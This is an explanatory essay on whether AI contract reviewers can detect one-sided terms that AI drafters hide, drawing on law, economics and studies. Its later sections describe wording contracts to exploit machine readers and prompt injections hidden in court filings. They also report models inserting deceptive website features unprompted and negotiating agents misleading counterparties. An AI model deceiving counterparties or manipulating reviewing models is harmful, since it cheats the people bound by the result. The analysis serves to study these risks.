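# Can AI reviewers catch one-sided terms hidden by AI drafters?

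## What a planted one-sided term is, and what it means to catch one

Usually one party writes a contract, or pays a lawyer to, and the other party reads it, pays someone to read it, or signs without reading. AI language models now do some of this work on both sides. The drafter is the AI model that writes the document, and the reviewer is the AI model that checks it for the party the document will bind. That party has the most to lose, and it decides whether to sign after seeing the reviewer's report and perhaps skimming the contract.

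A one-sided term is a provision, or a combination of provisions, that shifts cost, risk or power to one party without a matching benefit. A planted term is a one-sided term that the drafter included on purpose and worded so that nobody would notice it. Can a reviewer reliably find planted terms, especially when the drafter is more capable than the reviewer? The same question applies to company policies and to computer code, where the equivalent of a planted term is a backdoor, which is code added on purpose to give someone hidden access or control.

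Lawyers have adopted these tools quickly. In the survey for Everlaw's *In-House Innovation Report* (2026), 86% of 300 in-house legal professionals in the US reported that their teams use generative AI for legal work, up from 52% in 2025 and 23% in 2024. LexisNexis' *Scaling up*, based on a mid-2026 survey of 543 UK legal professionals, puts adoption at 94%. Both companies sell software to lawyers, and general use is only a rough guide to how often AI works on both sides of the same contract. According to Dynamic Business' *Tech Tuesday* (2026), a guide to 49 contract tools, some AI platforms can already approve compliant agreements with no human involved, in which case only the AI reviews the contract.

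The marketing writer Seth Godin argues in *Have your AI call my AI* (2026) that AI makes it significantly easier to bury unfair clauses in agreements, so nobody should sign anything that their own AI has not read. This is an opinion, and he gives no data to support it. His advice only works if the reviewing AI can find the clauses that the drafting AI has buried.

### Hard bargains, unfair terms, errors and planted terms

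A hard bargain is a one-sided term stated openly. A supplier with no competitors writes "the price rises 8% a year" on the first page, and the customer signs because it has no alternative. The reviewer should mention the term, but nobody has hidden it. A legally unfair term is one that a court would refuse to enforce, and it can also be visible.

A drafting error is a term that nobody intended, and AI drafters make these too. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026), a study of 22 types of AI-written clauses, starts from the observation that a clause can look polished and still fail on substance. It gives the example of a privacy clause that fails to separate the duties of the company that decides how to use personal data from those of the company that only processes it. An error like this may hurt either side, including the side whose model made it.

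A planted term needs both intent and concealment. Lawyers' ethics committees had already drawn this line for human drafters. In November 2015 the Nassau County Bar Association answered a real-estate lawyer who wanted to replace the standard text of a pre-printed form with different terms and send it to the other side without comment. The committee said this would be dishonest if the new words could pass for the form's own. If the change is noticeable, the lawyer has no duty to point it out, because the lawyer on the other side has a duty to read. The committee added that modern software makes a disguised change nearly impossible to spot unless someone compares the document with the standard form word for word.

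A planted term can be hard to tell from an error, as an example from the State Bar of California shows. *Formal Opinion 2013-189* considers an imaginary sale of a company for $5 million, in which the seller promises not to compete with the company afterwards. A section near the front of the 50-page draft allocates $2 million of the price to that promise, and a section near the back limits the buyer's remedy for a breach to the allocated amount. A revised draft then cuts the allocation to $1. Neither section looks alarming alone, but together they make the promise worthless because the buyer could recover only $1 if the seller broke it.

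In the committee's first scenario the buyer's own lawyer makes this change by mistake, and the seller's lawyer notices and keeps quiet. The committee found no duty to speak up. In the second, the seller's lawyer makes the change in order to gut the promise, and the marked-up copy fails, by accident, to show it. Once the lawyer discovers this, staying silent "might" be deceit. (The committee had been firmer in an earlier draft: in *Formal Opinion Interim No. 11-0002* the silence simply was deceit.)

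The change to the contract is the same in both scenarios, so a reviewer that has only the final text cannot tell whether the term was a mistake or was planted. The buyer doesn't need it to, since the promise is worthless either way. Intent still matters because a drafter that plants a term can choose its place and wording with the reader in mind, which doesn't happen with accidental errors. A reviewer's record on accidental flaws will therefore probably overstate how well it catches planted ones.

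### What the law counts as unfair

The main European test is in Article 3(1) of the EU's *Council Directive 93/13/EEC on unfair terms in consumer contracts* (1993). A term that was not individually negotiated is unfair if it breaches good faith and creates a "significant imbalance" in the parties' rights and obligations, to the consumer's detriment. The terms of a standard-form contract are almost by definition not individually negotiated, because one party writes the contract and offers it to many others. Under the directive's recitals, courts assessing good faith should consider the parties' bargaining strength and any inducement the consumer had to agree. Under Article 4, a court weighs the term together with all the other terms of the contract, but does not judge whether the price is a good one, provided the wording is plain.

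An annex lists 17 kinds of term that may be unfair. The list is only indicative, and many clauses stay in doubt until a court rules. So *CLAUDETTE* (Lippi, Palka and colleagues, 2018), which describes a program that marks suspect clauses, calls such clauses "potentially unfair".

The American doctrine of unconscionability is set out in section 2-302 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that US states enact for themselves. Under New York's version, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Unconscionable Contract or Clause*, a court may refuse to enforce the whole contract, drop the offending clause, or limit what the clause does. Under the official comment, which the D.C. Council (1963) prints with its own enactment, the test is whether a clause is "so one-sided as to be unconscionable" in its commercial setting at the time of signing. In one case in the comment, a contract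 for a shipment of catsup limited the time for complaints, but the defect showed up only under a microscope, and the court held that the limit did not apply. The section itself covers sales of goods, but according to a 1996 comment that the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes (1965) prints beside the state's text, the rule has since passed into the general common law, so it can apply to contracts for services too.

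Neither test gives much protection to a business that signs a bad deal. The European directive protects only natural persons acting outside their trade or profession, so it does not cover a bakery that leases an oven. The American rule does cover businesses, but its stated aim is to prevent "oppression and unfair surprise", and the comment says the rule does not disturb the allocation of risk that comes from superior bargaining power. A term between two companies can therefore be one-sided and still be lawful and binding. A reviewer that checks only for illegality will pass such a term, and it may be too late to object after the contract is signed.

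### A worked example: the renewal contract

A company buys a service for 10,000 a year, with a first term of one year. The contract contains these three clauses, several pages apart:

- The contract renews for three years unless the customer gives notice within one 30-day window before the term ends.
- The price rises each year by inflation or by 8%, whichever is higher.
- The supplier may end the contract at any time on 30 days' notice.

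The customer has no such right to leave. Each clause looks usual, since automatic renewal, inflation-linked prices and termination on notice are all common in contracts. But if the customer misses the window, the next three years cost at least 35,061 in total (10,800, then 11,664, then 12,597). With inflation at 2% and no 8% floor, they would cost 31,216.

The extra 3,845 is the smaller part of the harm. If the market price of the service falls, the customer is still bound by the contract. If it rises faster than 8%, the supplier can give 30 days' notice and offer a new contract at the new price. Together, the clauses let only the supplier choose between the contract price and the market price. If the customer misses the next window too, the following three years cost at least 44,167.

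For a consumer, all three clauses resemble entries in the annex to the European Union directive: a right to dissolve the contract that only the supplier has, automatic extension with an unreasonably early deadline for objecting, and price increases without a right to cancel. But a supplier's lawyer could point out that a window open until the last day of the term is hardly "early", and that the annex exempts lawful price-indexation clauses if the contract explicitly describes the method. The directive does not apply to business customers.

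Some countries do protect small businesses, and a contract much like this one has been to court in Australia. *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v JJ Richards & Sons Pty Ltd* (Federal Court of Australia, 2017) concerned a waste-collection firm that had signed or renewed at least 26,000 standard-form contracts in under a year. The contracts mostly ran for one to five years, and they renewed for the same period unless someone gave notice in the last 30 days. The firm could raise prices on 30 days' notice, for reasons "such as but not limited to" its costs, and the customer could not leave in response. The judge accepted that a small business might easily miss the window, that the firm had no duty to send a reminder, and that the price and exclusivity clauses made the renewal clause worse. The Commission's account, *JJ Richards contract terms declared unfair and void*, quotes the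 finding that the terms "tend to exacerbate each other".

JJ Richards agreed to the orders, so the case was never really contested in court. Under the Australian test, a term can be transparent and still unfair, so the case shows that the combination does harm but doesn't establish whether anyone meant to hide it.

### Three levels of catching it

Catching a planted term can mean quite different things. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) tests models on real contracts with flaws inserted by AI. In the easiest task, the model answers yes or no to whether the document contains a discrepancy. In the hardest, it must quote the faulty passage, explain what is wrong with it and, where the flaw breaks a law, name the law.

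At the lowest level, a reviewer of the renewal contract reports only that something is wrong. The report is true but nearly useless, because the customer can only refuse to sign or pay a lawyer to start from scratch.

At the second level, the reviewer points to the clauses, and its score depends on how locations are counted. Roy Choudhury and colleagues count a location as correct if the passage the model quotes shares at least one sentence with the inserted flaw. If an answer key recorded the three clauses of the renewal contract as a single flaw, a reviewer that marked only the renewal clause would get full credit under this rule even though it missed the price floor and the supplier's exit. Missing text is even harder to point to. The same paper cites an American case, Perini v. Greate Bay, in which a builder's contract lacked a waiver of consequential damages and the omission led to a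 liability of $14.5 million, more than twenty times the fee. In the renewal contract, the missing text is the customer's own right to leave.

*ContractEval* (2025) tests 19 models on clause-level review. Each model does the work of a junior legal assistant, who is given a concern, such as who owns a patent, and pulls out the clauses that bear on it. A customer could ask for the renewal clause in the same way if they already suspected it, but a planted term works on customers who don't.

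At the third level, the reviewer explains the harm, which is that a customer who misses this window owes at least 35,061 and cannot leave, although the supplier can. One way to work out the harm is to compare the contract with the term to the same contract without it, a comparison the Federal Court of Australia adopted from earlier case law. This explanation lets the customer ask for a specific change, such as a one-year renewal or a right to leave on the same notice as the supplier. It may cite no law, because there may be none that applies between businesses.

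### Counting catches and false alarms

Suppose a reviewer reads 100 contracts, and 10 of them contain a planted term. The numbers here are invented.

| | Planted term present | Sound contract | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flags it | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Reviewer passes it | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of flawed contracts that the reviewer flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound contracts that the reviewer flags, here 18 of 90, or 20%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 8 of 26, or 31%. The base rate is the share of all contracts reviewed that are flawed, here 10%.

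A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, since a reviewer that flags every contract catches every planted term. Accuracy alone also tells us little. The reviewer in the table judges 80 of 100 contracts correctly, but a reviewer that never flags anything would judge 90 correctly.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *b* the base rate, then

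precision = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

When half the contracts contain a planted term, as they might in an experiment, the same reviewer has a precision of 80%. Its precision drops to about 4%, or roughly 25 flags for every real catch, if only one contract in 100 contains one. Nobody knows how common planted terms are in real contracts, and well-hidden ones are hard to count by design.

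The figures also depend on whether we count clauses or contracts, and on what counts as a catch. A reviewer that wrongly flags 2% of sound clauses will flag something in about 55% of sound contracts with 40 clauses each, if its mistakes are independent. If the reviewer in the table raised the alarm on 8 of the 10 planted terms, located 6 and explained 4, its detection rate is 80%, 60% or 40%, depending on which of these the customer needs.

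People who disagree widely about how often reviewers will catch planted terms tend to hold one of three views. The first is that AI reviewers will expose hidden terms because they can read every line of every contract. The second is that a capable drafter can evade detection because it chooses what to hide and how. The third is that detection depends mostly on what reference text the reviewer can check the draft against, such as an agreed term sheet, an earlier version, a model contract or a statute.

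## The case that machine readers will expose hidden terms

Those who expect AI reviewers to catch hidden terms argue that sellers rarely need clever wording to hide a clause, because putting it on page 14 of a document that few people read works just as well. An AI model can read the whole document for a few cents. If inattention protects one-sided terms, AI review should remove most of that protection.

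### Almost nobody reads

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009; figures from the final 2014 version) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement. The visitors belonged to a panel of American households that had let a research company record every page they visited and how long they stayed, so the study didn't depend on what people say about their own reading. People tend to overstate how much they read. In one survey of 147 students cited in the paper, 60% claimed to read or skim at least part of a contract before agreeing to it.

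The 2009 draft, which has a smaller sample of 66 companies, gives more detail. Bakos and colleagues used a generous standard, counting any visit to a licence page of at least one second as opening the licence, yet only six of the 3,534 visitors who began to check out had opened it. Half of the visits to a licence page lasted 29 seconds or less, while the average retail licence had 2,277 words and would take eight to ten minutes to read.

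In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) went further and planted terms themselves. They asked 543 students to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network that the students thought they were evaluating before its launch (WTOP, *Social network requires giving up first-born; nobody notices*, 2016). The terms of service allowed NameDrop to share users' data with the US National Security Agency and with employers, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Almost all the participants (98%) missed these clauses. The terms would have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read, but the students spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The 7% who declined the terms spent about 90 seconds longer on them than the rest.

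Only the length of the document hid the NameDrop clauses, though, and a model told to look for alarming clauses should have no trouble finding one that demands a child. The experiment is good evidence that sellers need very little concealment to get terms past human consumers, but poor evidence about whether a model would catch a term worded to look ordinary.

The software company PC Pitstop tried hiding a benefit instead of a burden. According to its *February 2005 Newsletter* (2005), the licence for a $30 program offered money to anyone who got in touch, and the first customer to do so, after five months and more than 3,000 sales, received $1,000. The columnist Larry Magid, in an article the company reprinted in *It Pays To Read License Agreements (7 Years Later)* (2012), gives the figures as four months and 3,000 downloads, and says this is "not a scientific sample". Some customers may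 also have read the offer and taken it for a joke.

All of this evidence concerns people buying cheap software or joining a free website. A company that negotiates a supply contract usually does have someone read it, and terms slip through for a different reason: people read clauses one at a time. A contract with 40 clauses contains 780 pairs of clauses and 9,880 sets of three, and no lawyer checks them all for combinations like the one in the renewal contract. A machine could at least try. (It would need to be very accurate, since wrongly flagging one set of three in 1,000 would mean about ten false alarms per contract.)

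### How a few readers could protect everyone

The optimists rely on what legal scholars call the informed-minority argument, that a fairly small number of careful buyers can protect all the others, even those who don't read the terms. The best-known version is in *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information* (Schwartz and Wilde, 1979).

Some buyers compare several sellers, and others take the first offer they see. In a mass market the seller can't tell them apart, and writing a separate contract for each group would cost too much, so everyone gets the same offer. If the seller makes that offer worse, it earns more from the buyers who don't compare but loses the buyers who do. Once enough buyers compare, the loss is bigger than the gain, so the seller keeps the offer good, which also benefits the buyers who don't compare.

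How many is enough? Schwartz and Wilde work this out for clothes dryers. Suppose a dryer costs the seller $200 in variable costs and sells for $400, and the $200 margin just covers the seller's fixed costs and a normal return. Buyers would pay up to $500 if they had to. A seller who charges $500 makes $300 on each dryer, but sells only to people who don't compare. Two thirds of $300 is $200, so the seller comes out ahead only by keeping more than two thirds of its customers. If at least a third of buyers compare, raising the price doesn't pay. In general, the share of buyers who compare must be at least

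1 − *m* / *M*,

where *m* is the seller's margin per customer on the good offer and *M* is its margin on the bad one.

The same calculation applies to a hidden term. In the renewal contract, if inflation is 2% and every customer misses the first window, the 8% floor brings the supplier 45,061 per customer over four years instead of 41,216. A software supplier that can serve one more customer for almost nothing would lose money by including the floor if more than about 8.5% of customers refused to sign because of it. If serving a customer costs 30,000 over the four years, margins are thinner and the break-even refusal rate rises to about 26%.

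Schwartz and Wilde saw that terms are harder to compare than prices. They describe a market in which every seller hides the same costly clause in fine print and complex language. Competition pushes down the prices buyers can see, but the true price, including the clause, stays higher. They thought this unlikely in a market with real price competition unless a large share of the comparison shoppers ignored terms. As an encouraging example, they noted that American car makers began to compete on warranties in the 1960s, even though the standard warranty in the late 1950s was in fine print and arcane legal language.

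The evidence from software licences is less encouraging. Bakos and colleagues estimated that including a year of maintenance and support, an important buyer-friendly term, costs the seller about 20% of the product's price. Offering it would be profitable only if about 20% of shoppers read the licence and walked away when the term was missing. Only about 0.1% read it. Courts have nonetheless relied on the argument that competition among vendors protects consumers. In the 1996 case ProCD v. Zeidenberg, which Bakos and colleagues discuss, an American appeals court enforced a software licence partly on that ground.

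Sellers don't always write the worst possible terms when few buyers read them. The same paper cites a study of 647 software licences in which almost all were harsher on the buyer than the law's default rules, but not all were as harsh as the law allows. Concern for reputation may hold sellers back, in which case machine readers have somewhat less to fix than the low reading rates suggest.

### Where the missing readers could come from

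Shoppers can already open a licence online with almost no effort. Bakos and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is reading and understanding it. Language models make that much easier. In *Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers* (2022), Arbel and Becher proposed using them as "smart readers" that would simplify a contract, adapt the explanation to the person reading, interpret particular terms and rank the contract against others.

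Ranking matters most for the informed-minority argument, which needs buyers who compare contracts, not just understand one. In *Contracts and Privacy Policies in the Age of Smart Readers*, a short essay for general readers in The Regulatory Review, the same two authors describe a tool that scores a contract, gives the industry average and points to competitors with better terms. A hidden clause would then work more like a price, which buyers can see before they pay.

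Arbel and Becher suggest that even modest uptake could create an informed minority. For the renewal contract, the supplier would lose by including the floor once somewhere between 8.5% and 26% of customers used a reviewer, assuming the reviewer always caught the floor and customers always acted on the warning. If the reviewer caught it half the time, that threshold would rise to between 17% and 51%. False alarms further reduce a supplier's reason to write sound contracts, because it loses customers over those too.

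Arbel and Becher concede that consumers may not use these tools, even if the tools are free. Bakos and colleagues also checked their 2007 browsing data to see whether shoppers learned about licences from other websites, such as product reviews. In 148,552 visits they found only three shoppers who had looked at such sites, two of whom had downloaded EULAlyzer, an early program for analysing licences. The 2007 data are a weak guide, though, because those shoppers had to find the program themselves, while an AI assistant that does the shopping could read the terms without being asked.

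A more serious problem for the argument is that sellers may learn to tell who is reading. Schwartz and Wilde accept that careful buyers would then no longer protect everybody else, since sellers would offer them good terms and other buyers worse ones. They thought this would be rare in mass markets, where assessing each customer costs more than it earns, and more feasible in a car showroom, where the salesperson spends an hour with the buyer. It could be cheap on a website, where a seller might recognise an AI agent opening the terms page and show ordinary visitors a different contract. Arbel and Becher warn that firms might offer worse terms to people who don't use a smart reader.

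In that case, people who use a machine reader would keep their protection, but those who don't would no longer benefit from other people's use of one. In a contract negotiated between two companies, the customer doesn't have that benefit anyway, because the supplier is writing for one customer. The customer's protection depends on how good its own reviewer is, and the supplier can often see from the marked-up drafts what that reviewer has noticed.

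### What early smart readers kept and dropped

The essay for The Regulatory Review reproduces a summary by GPT-3, a language model from 2020, that reduces a clause in a tablet's licence to two plain sentences about which country's law applies. The summary omits the licence's exclusion of a United Nations convention on sales contracts. That hardly matters to someone buying a tablet, but the authors found similar omissions when they tested newer models.

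In *How Smart are Smart Readers?* (2023, published as a book chapter in 2025), Arbel and Becher had AI models rewrite consumer contracts in simpler language. The contracts became 66.9% shorter, and the time needed to read one fell from nearly 21 minutes to about six. They also report that the best model made college-level text readable for fifth-grade students. On average, though, the text became easier by only about one and a half school grades, and some models made it harder.

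A shorter version of a contract is useful only if it keeps the harmful terms. Arbel and Becher identified 11 traps for unwary consumers in Spotify's terms and checked whether summaries by two models, ChatGPT-Turbo and Claude, still contained them. Both summaries kept most of the traps, but their omissions differed. This suggested to Arbel and Becher that one model might catch what the other missed, though they also suspected that models may systematically miss certain kinds of information. They tested only one contract and judged the summaries themselves.

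They then gave GPT-4 single clauses from well-known companies, where the errors are easier to see. Netflix's terms made payments non-refundable only to the extent the law permits. The summary dropped that qualification, so a customer with a legal right to a refund might never ask for one. The model also left out the customer's right to complain to state and federal agencies when it summarized the Wall Street Journal's arbitration clause. Both omissions make the contracts look harsher than they are.

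Other mistakes made a contract look more favorable to the user than it was, and these matter more for planted terms. The summary of Airbnb's privacy policy left out that the company may collect users' friend lists. Amazon's terms put the risk of a lost parcel on the buyer, which the summary worded as goods "are yours once we give them to the carrier". That is accurate, but few people would gather from it that they bear the loss if the parcel never arrives. On the three levels of catching, the model found the clause and put it in plain English but did not explain the harm.

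These models date from 2023 or earlier, and today's are several generations ahead. Some could take in only part of a long contract at once, so the researchers had to feed them the text in pieces. They expected the resulting errors to go away, and they were probably right. Reading the whole contract at once matters a good deal for catching combinations of clauses, because a model that sees the renewal clause and the price clause in separate pieces has little chance of connecting them. The models were also only summarising, so a reviewer instructed to look for one-sided terms might well have done better on the same contracts.

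However, Spotify's lawyers were not writing to get past a machine, and Arbel and Becher warn that firms may start to do so. A good score on these 11 traps is therefore much better evidence of how a reviewer will handle careless or merely self-interested drafting than of how it will handle terms planted to evade it.

In their 2022 article, Arbel and Becher conclude that a smart reader can't replace a lawyer, but that most everyday contracts never get a lawyer, and for those an imperfect summary is better than no reading at all. This seems right as long as the law stays as it is. But they also worried that judges and policymakers might become less vigilant too early once machines can read contracts. If courts began to hold consumers to whatever a machine could have told them, a consumer whose reviewer missed a term could end up worse off than one who has no reviewer today.

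### Is checking easier than writing?

The optimists can also argue more generally that checking work is often easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some effort by hand, but it is quick to check that 89 × 97 works.

A hidden contract term can be easier to recognise than to invent. In the State Bar of California's example, it takes skill to see that changing one figure will make the promise not to compete worthless, but a buyer with no legal training can see it once someone puts the two relevant sections side by side. So perhaps a weaker reviewer can keep a stronger drafter in check, because it only has to recognise the trick.

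The reviewer also gets more than one try. Suppose a single reading catches a particular planted term only 30% of the time. If the misses are independent, ten readings will catch it at least once about 97% of the time, and each extra reading costs next to nothing. The drafter has to get past all ten. (If the reviewer misses the term for the same reason every time, ten readings are no better than one.)

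In the multiplication example, someone supplies the 89 and the 97. A drafter that plants a term gives the reviewer no such help, so the reviewer must find the two sections that belong together before it can check them quickly. If it reports a trap, it can point to the two sections and a sum, which the customer can verify. If it reports no trap, it has nothing comparable to show, and the customer has to trust it.

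Repeated readings also help only if someone can tell real problems from false alarms, and for some terms that is hard even after the reviewer has flagged the right words. For example, the Australian firm JJ Richards had an open-ended right to raise its prices. That could be a trap or normal flexibility in a contract that may run for five years, depending on how the firm uses the power, and a customer may never find out whether a given increase reflected higher costs.

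Economists call a quality a "credence" quality when a buyer can't judge it even after using the product. Schwartz and Wilde give the example of a car repair that may not have been necessary, and note that none of the models behind their argument cover such qualities. Vague discretion in a contract is similar, because if the reviewer flags the clause and the drafter gives a plausible commercial reason for it, the customer has no quick way to tell which is right.

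## The case that a capable drafter can keep ahead of its reviewer

A drafter needs to hide a one-sided term in only one place, which it chooses. The reviewer doesn't know where that is, or whether there is anything to find, so it has to look everywhere. Pessimists think this advantage outweighs the reviewer's speed and patience. They also think a reviewer's average test score is weak evidence of how it will do against a drafter that is trying to get past it.

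### One weak spot is enough

Suppose a one-sided term could appear in ten kinds of places in a contract, and a reviewer catches 90% of such terms in nine of them and 20% in the tenth. (These numbers are invented.) The reviewer scores 83% on a test that spreads the terms evenly across all ten. But a drafter with information about this weakness will put its one-sided terms in the tenth kind of place, where the reviewer catches only 20% of them.

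A test can also hide the weak spot almost completely. If only one test flaw in 100 is of the tenth kind, the reviewer scores 89.3%, yet the drafter faces a detection rate of 20%. Unless a reviewer is equally good everywhere, its average score will be higher than its lowest detection rate, and will overstate the protection against a drafter that knows the reviewer. A customer who worries about planted terms should prefer a reviewer that catches 75% of flaws in every kind of place to the one that averages 83%.

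Real reviewers also have uneven accuracy, and the 19 models in *ContractEval* did markedly worse on less common or longer clauses. The models were told what to look for, so the result doesn't directly measure how well they notice one-sided terms on their own. But a model that often misses an unusual clause when asked about it probably won't do better unprompted.

The value of a hidden term to the supplier depends on both what it brings in and how likely the reviewer is to miss it. Suppose the customer strikes out whatever the reviewer catches. A term that brings the supplier 5,000 is worth 500 on average if it sits where the reviewer catches 90% of flaws. A term that brings only 1,000 is worth 800 if it sits where the reviewer catches 20%. So the drafter may well choose a smaller trap that it can expect to keep. This limits the damage per contract, but a supplier with thousands of customers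 might still find it worthwhile.

To do any of this, the drafter needs information about the reviewer's weaknesses but does not need to be more capable than the reviewer. A more capable drafter could probably predict those weaknesses better. If the customer uses a reviewer that anyone can buy, any drafter could also find them by testing drafts on the same product.

### Harm without a bad sentence

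One-sided terms are harder to catch when the harm comes from several clauses combined, as in the renewal contract. A reviewer that judges each clause separately could reasonably pass the three-year renewal, the price floor and the supplier's right to end the contract on 30 days' notice. To find the harm, the reviewer has to read the clauses together and ask what happens to a customer who misses the window and then sees the market price fall.

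Courts are expected to read more widely than this. Under Article 4 of the European Union directive on unfair terms, a court also considers the terms of any other contract on which the disputed one depends. American courts have a similar rule in the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of contract law that courts often follow but don't have to. Under section 202, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Contract Law*, courts should interpret a document as a whole and together with all other documents in the same transaction. An AI reviewer can do this only if the customer gives it all the documents, and the customer can easily forget a price list on the supplier's website.

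A missing protection is even harder to catch. The renewal and the price floor would hardly matter if the customer could leave on 30 days' notice, as the supplier can. But the contract has no sentence about this for the reviewer to flag, so the reviewer has to compare the contract with its own idea of a fair one. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) make the same point about people using shopping websites, who can notice missing information only if they have a clear idea of what to expect. Roy Choudhury and colleagues, whose tests include omissions, say that developers have not trained today's models to detect risks from missing text.

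Every contract also leaves out thousands of possible clauses, nearly always for good reason. An office-cleaning contract, for example, doesn't need a patent clause. A reviewer that reports every omission will bury the one that matters, but if it reports only the usual omissions, the drafter has a reason to leave out a less usual protection.

Language models have strong expectations about what contracts contain. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) masked one clause in each of a set of contracts, then asked models who should win a dispute and what the missing clause had said. When the rest of the contract was removed too, the models seemed to answer from general expectations about contracts, and for some contracts this worked well. The paper presumes that these contracts matched industry norms. Such expectations could help a reviewer notice that a usual protection is missing, but they could also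 lead it to assume the usual deal when the contract quietly departs from it.

### Writing for the machine reader

As early as 2022, Arbel and Becher warned that firms might write contracts with language-model readers in mind. These "smart readers" rely on "black-box" models, whose inner workings are hard to inspect, and sophisticated parties can exploit that. Reviewing their article for Jotwell, Stacy-Ann Elvy quotes their definition of an adversarial attack, "a method of exploiting the statistical nature of machine learning models". She notes that such attacks could distort both the explanations that consumers get and the scores that compare one firm's contract with another's.

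The summary that made Amazon's lost-parcel term sound harmless did not require anyone at Amazon to plan it. Arbel and Becher worry about a firm that does plan such a summary, choosing among wordings with the same legal effect based on how a machine will interpret them. In their essay for The Regulatory Review, they add that the legal system is poorly equipped to detect or deter this. One reason may be that such a term can be perfectly clear to a judge who reads it slowly, which gives the firm a respectable defence.

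Some people have tried a cruder version in court. According to the OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026), a plaintiff hid instructions in court filings to sway any AI system that reviewed them. The court doesn't use AI, but it sanctioned the plaintiff. Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* reports that a Brazilian court's own AI flagged a hidden request for superficial scrutiny, and the lawyers were fined $16,000.

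The Brazilian case supports the optimists only slightly. A hidden instruction to a machine has no innocent purpose, so anyone who finds one will be suspicious. A planted term is harder to recognize because it is part of the contract and looks as if it belongs there.

Firms could also write vaguer contracts. In *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?*, the contracts scholar Hoffman suspects that firms may come to prefer standards such as "in the landlord's reasonable judgment", because a model arguing for a customer does best against explicit rules. Hoffman also considers the opposite prediction, that contracts will become more complete because firms can have an AI attack their drafts before any customer does. Hoffman offers no data, and has in mind customers who use AI to argue with a firm after something has gone wrong. But vaguer contracts would make a reviewer's job harder too, because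 it's difficult to show in advance that a discretionary power will do harm.

### A planted term can pass for a common mistake

AI drafters produce many one-sided terms that nobody seems to have intended. In *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, published in September 2026, four small models wrote clauses for contracts with businesses, consumers and governments, and a panel of three models rated 8,869 of them for legal risk. The panel rated about 59% "ambiguous or risk-prone" or worse, but put only seven clauses in the worst class. Typical faults in termination clauses included broad rights for one side to end the contract. One waiver clause read "User waives all legal claims permanently." The main weakness in consumer contracts was that they put too much risk on the consumer.

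The 59% probably overstates how bad everyday drafts are. Each prompt targeted one of 34 known kinds of failure, and the models were the cheap versions that firms use for high-volume work. People checked only about a tenth of the ratings. One of the four drafters, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was also on the rating panel, but its drafts had the largest share of high-risk clauses (27.9%, against 12.8% for GPT-5.4 Nano), so it doesn't seem to have rated its own drafts leniently.

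Because ordinary drafts contain faults like these, a planted term is easy to explain away as an accident. Suppose 20 drafts in 100 contain a one-sided termination right by accident and one contains it on purpose. When a reviewer finds such a right, there is only a 1 in 21 chance that it was planted. But the reviewer can flag all 21 without knowing the intent, so it is much harder to tell that a term was planted than to see that it is harmful, unless reviewers or customers get so used to these clauses that they stop objecting.

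The supplier still gains by hiding its motive. The planted term from earlier brings in 1,000 and the reviewer catches it 20% of the time, so it is worth 800 on average before any penalty for getting caught. Planting it stops being profitable only if getting caught costs the supplier more than 4,000. An angry customer who cancels a contract worth 10,000 a year might well cost that much, but a customer who believes the drafting software made a mistake will accept an apology and a corrected clause, which cost the supplier almost nothing.

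Comparing many contracts might help a reviewer distinguish deliberately one-sided terms from honest mistakes, because honest mistakes should sometimes hurt the drafter. Among human drafters, they do. Hoffman's *Consumer Contracts are Fairly Readable, Suprisingly Sloppy, and Sometimes Irrelevant* describes research on arbitration clauses, many of them so badly written that they lost value for the firm itself. Some require a party to pay the fees without specifying which party. It is therefore suspicious if a supplier's mistakes nearly always favour the supplier, but it doesn't prove intent, because the small models in the September study also tilted consumer contracts toward the provider, and there is no sign that anyone told them to.

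### Do models plant terms unprompted?

There seems to be no documented case of a deployed model planting a one-sided term in a contract unprompted. This is only mildly reassuring, since reviewers would miss a well-hidden term and would probably mistake one they caught for a drafting error.

The nearest evidence comes from web design. Chen and colleagues asked four models from 2025 to write 1,080 parts of shopping websites, such as shopping carts and membership forms, and four interaction designers looked for features that steer or trick users. Without instructions about whose interests to serve, the models put at least one such feature in 52.5% of the parts. Across all the instructions tested, 81.9% of the parts for cancelling a membership contained at least one, and the worst of these let the customer pause the membership but not end it.

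When the researchers told the models to maximise sales, order size and similar business measures, without mentioning deception, the overall share rose to 68.3%. Telling the models to follow principles of good usability lowered the share only to 46.7%, and that difference from the baseline could be due to chance. In a second, smaller experiment, a list of human values such as informed consent and privacy gave the lowest share, 38.9%, against a baseline of 54.2% for the same parts and models, but the differences in that experiment could also be due to chance.

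The bar for "deceptive" was fairly low. The most common finding was the use of colour, such as a bright red button meant to hurry the customer. Asked to explain their designs, the models openly wrote that red would "create urgency or excitement to attract clicks and boost sales". They had probably learned this from commercial websites, which is different from hiding a one-sided term. But 114 of the findings concerned hidden or missing information, which is closer to doing so. If contracts work the same way, a supplier could get one-sided drafts just by telling its model to protect revenue, without asking it to hide anything.

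Models that act for one side in a negotiation also mislead the other side. In one example from *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a seller's agent that would have accepted $1.29 offered $1.95 and called it a fair price. The buyer's agent, which ran on the same model, did not know the seller's limit. When the researchers trained agents to get better deals, the agents became stronger bargainers but less honest. Training buyer and seller together didn't fix this, and led to aggressive bargaining that favoured the seller and left the two sides worse off in total than untrained agents. These agents haggled over prices and did not draft clauses, but training a drafter on how much money its contracts make would reward something similar.

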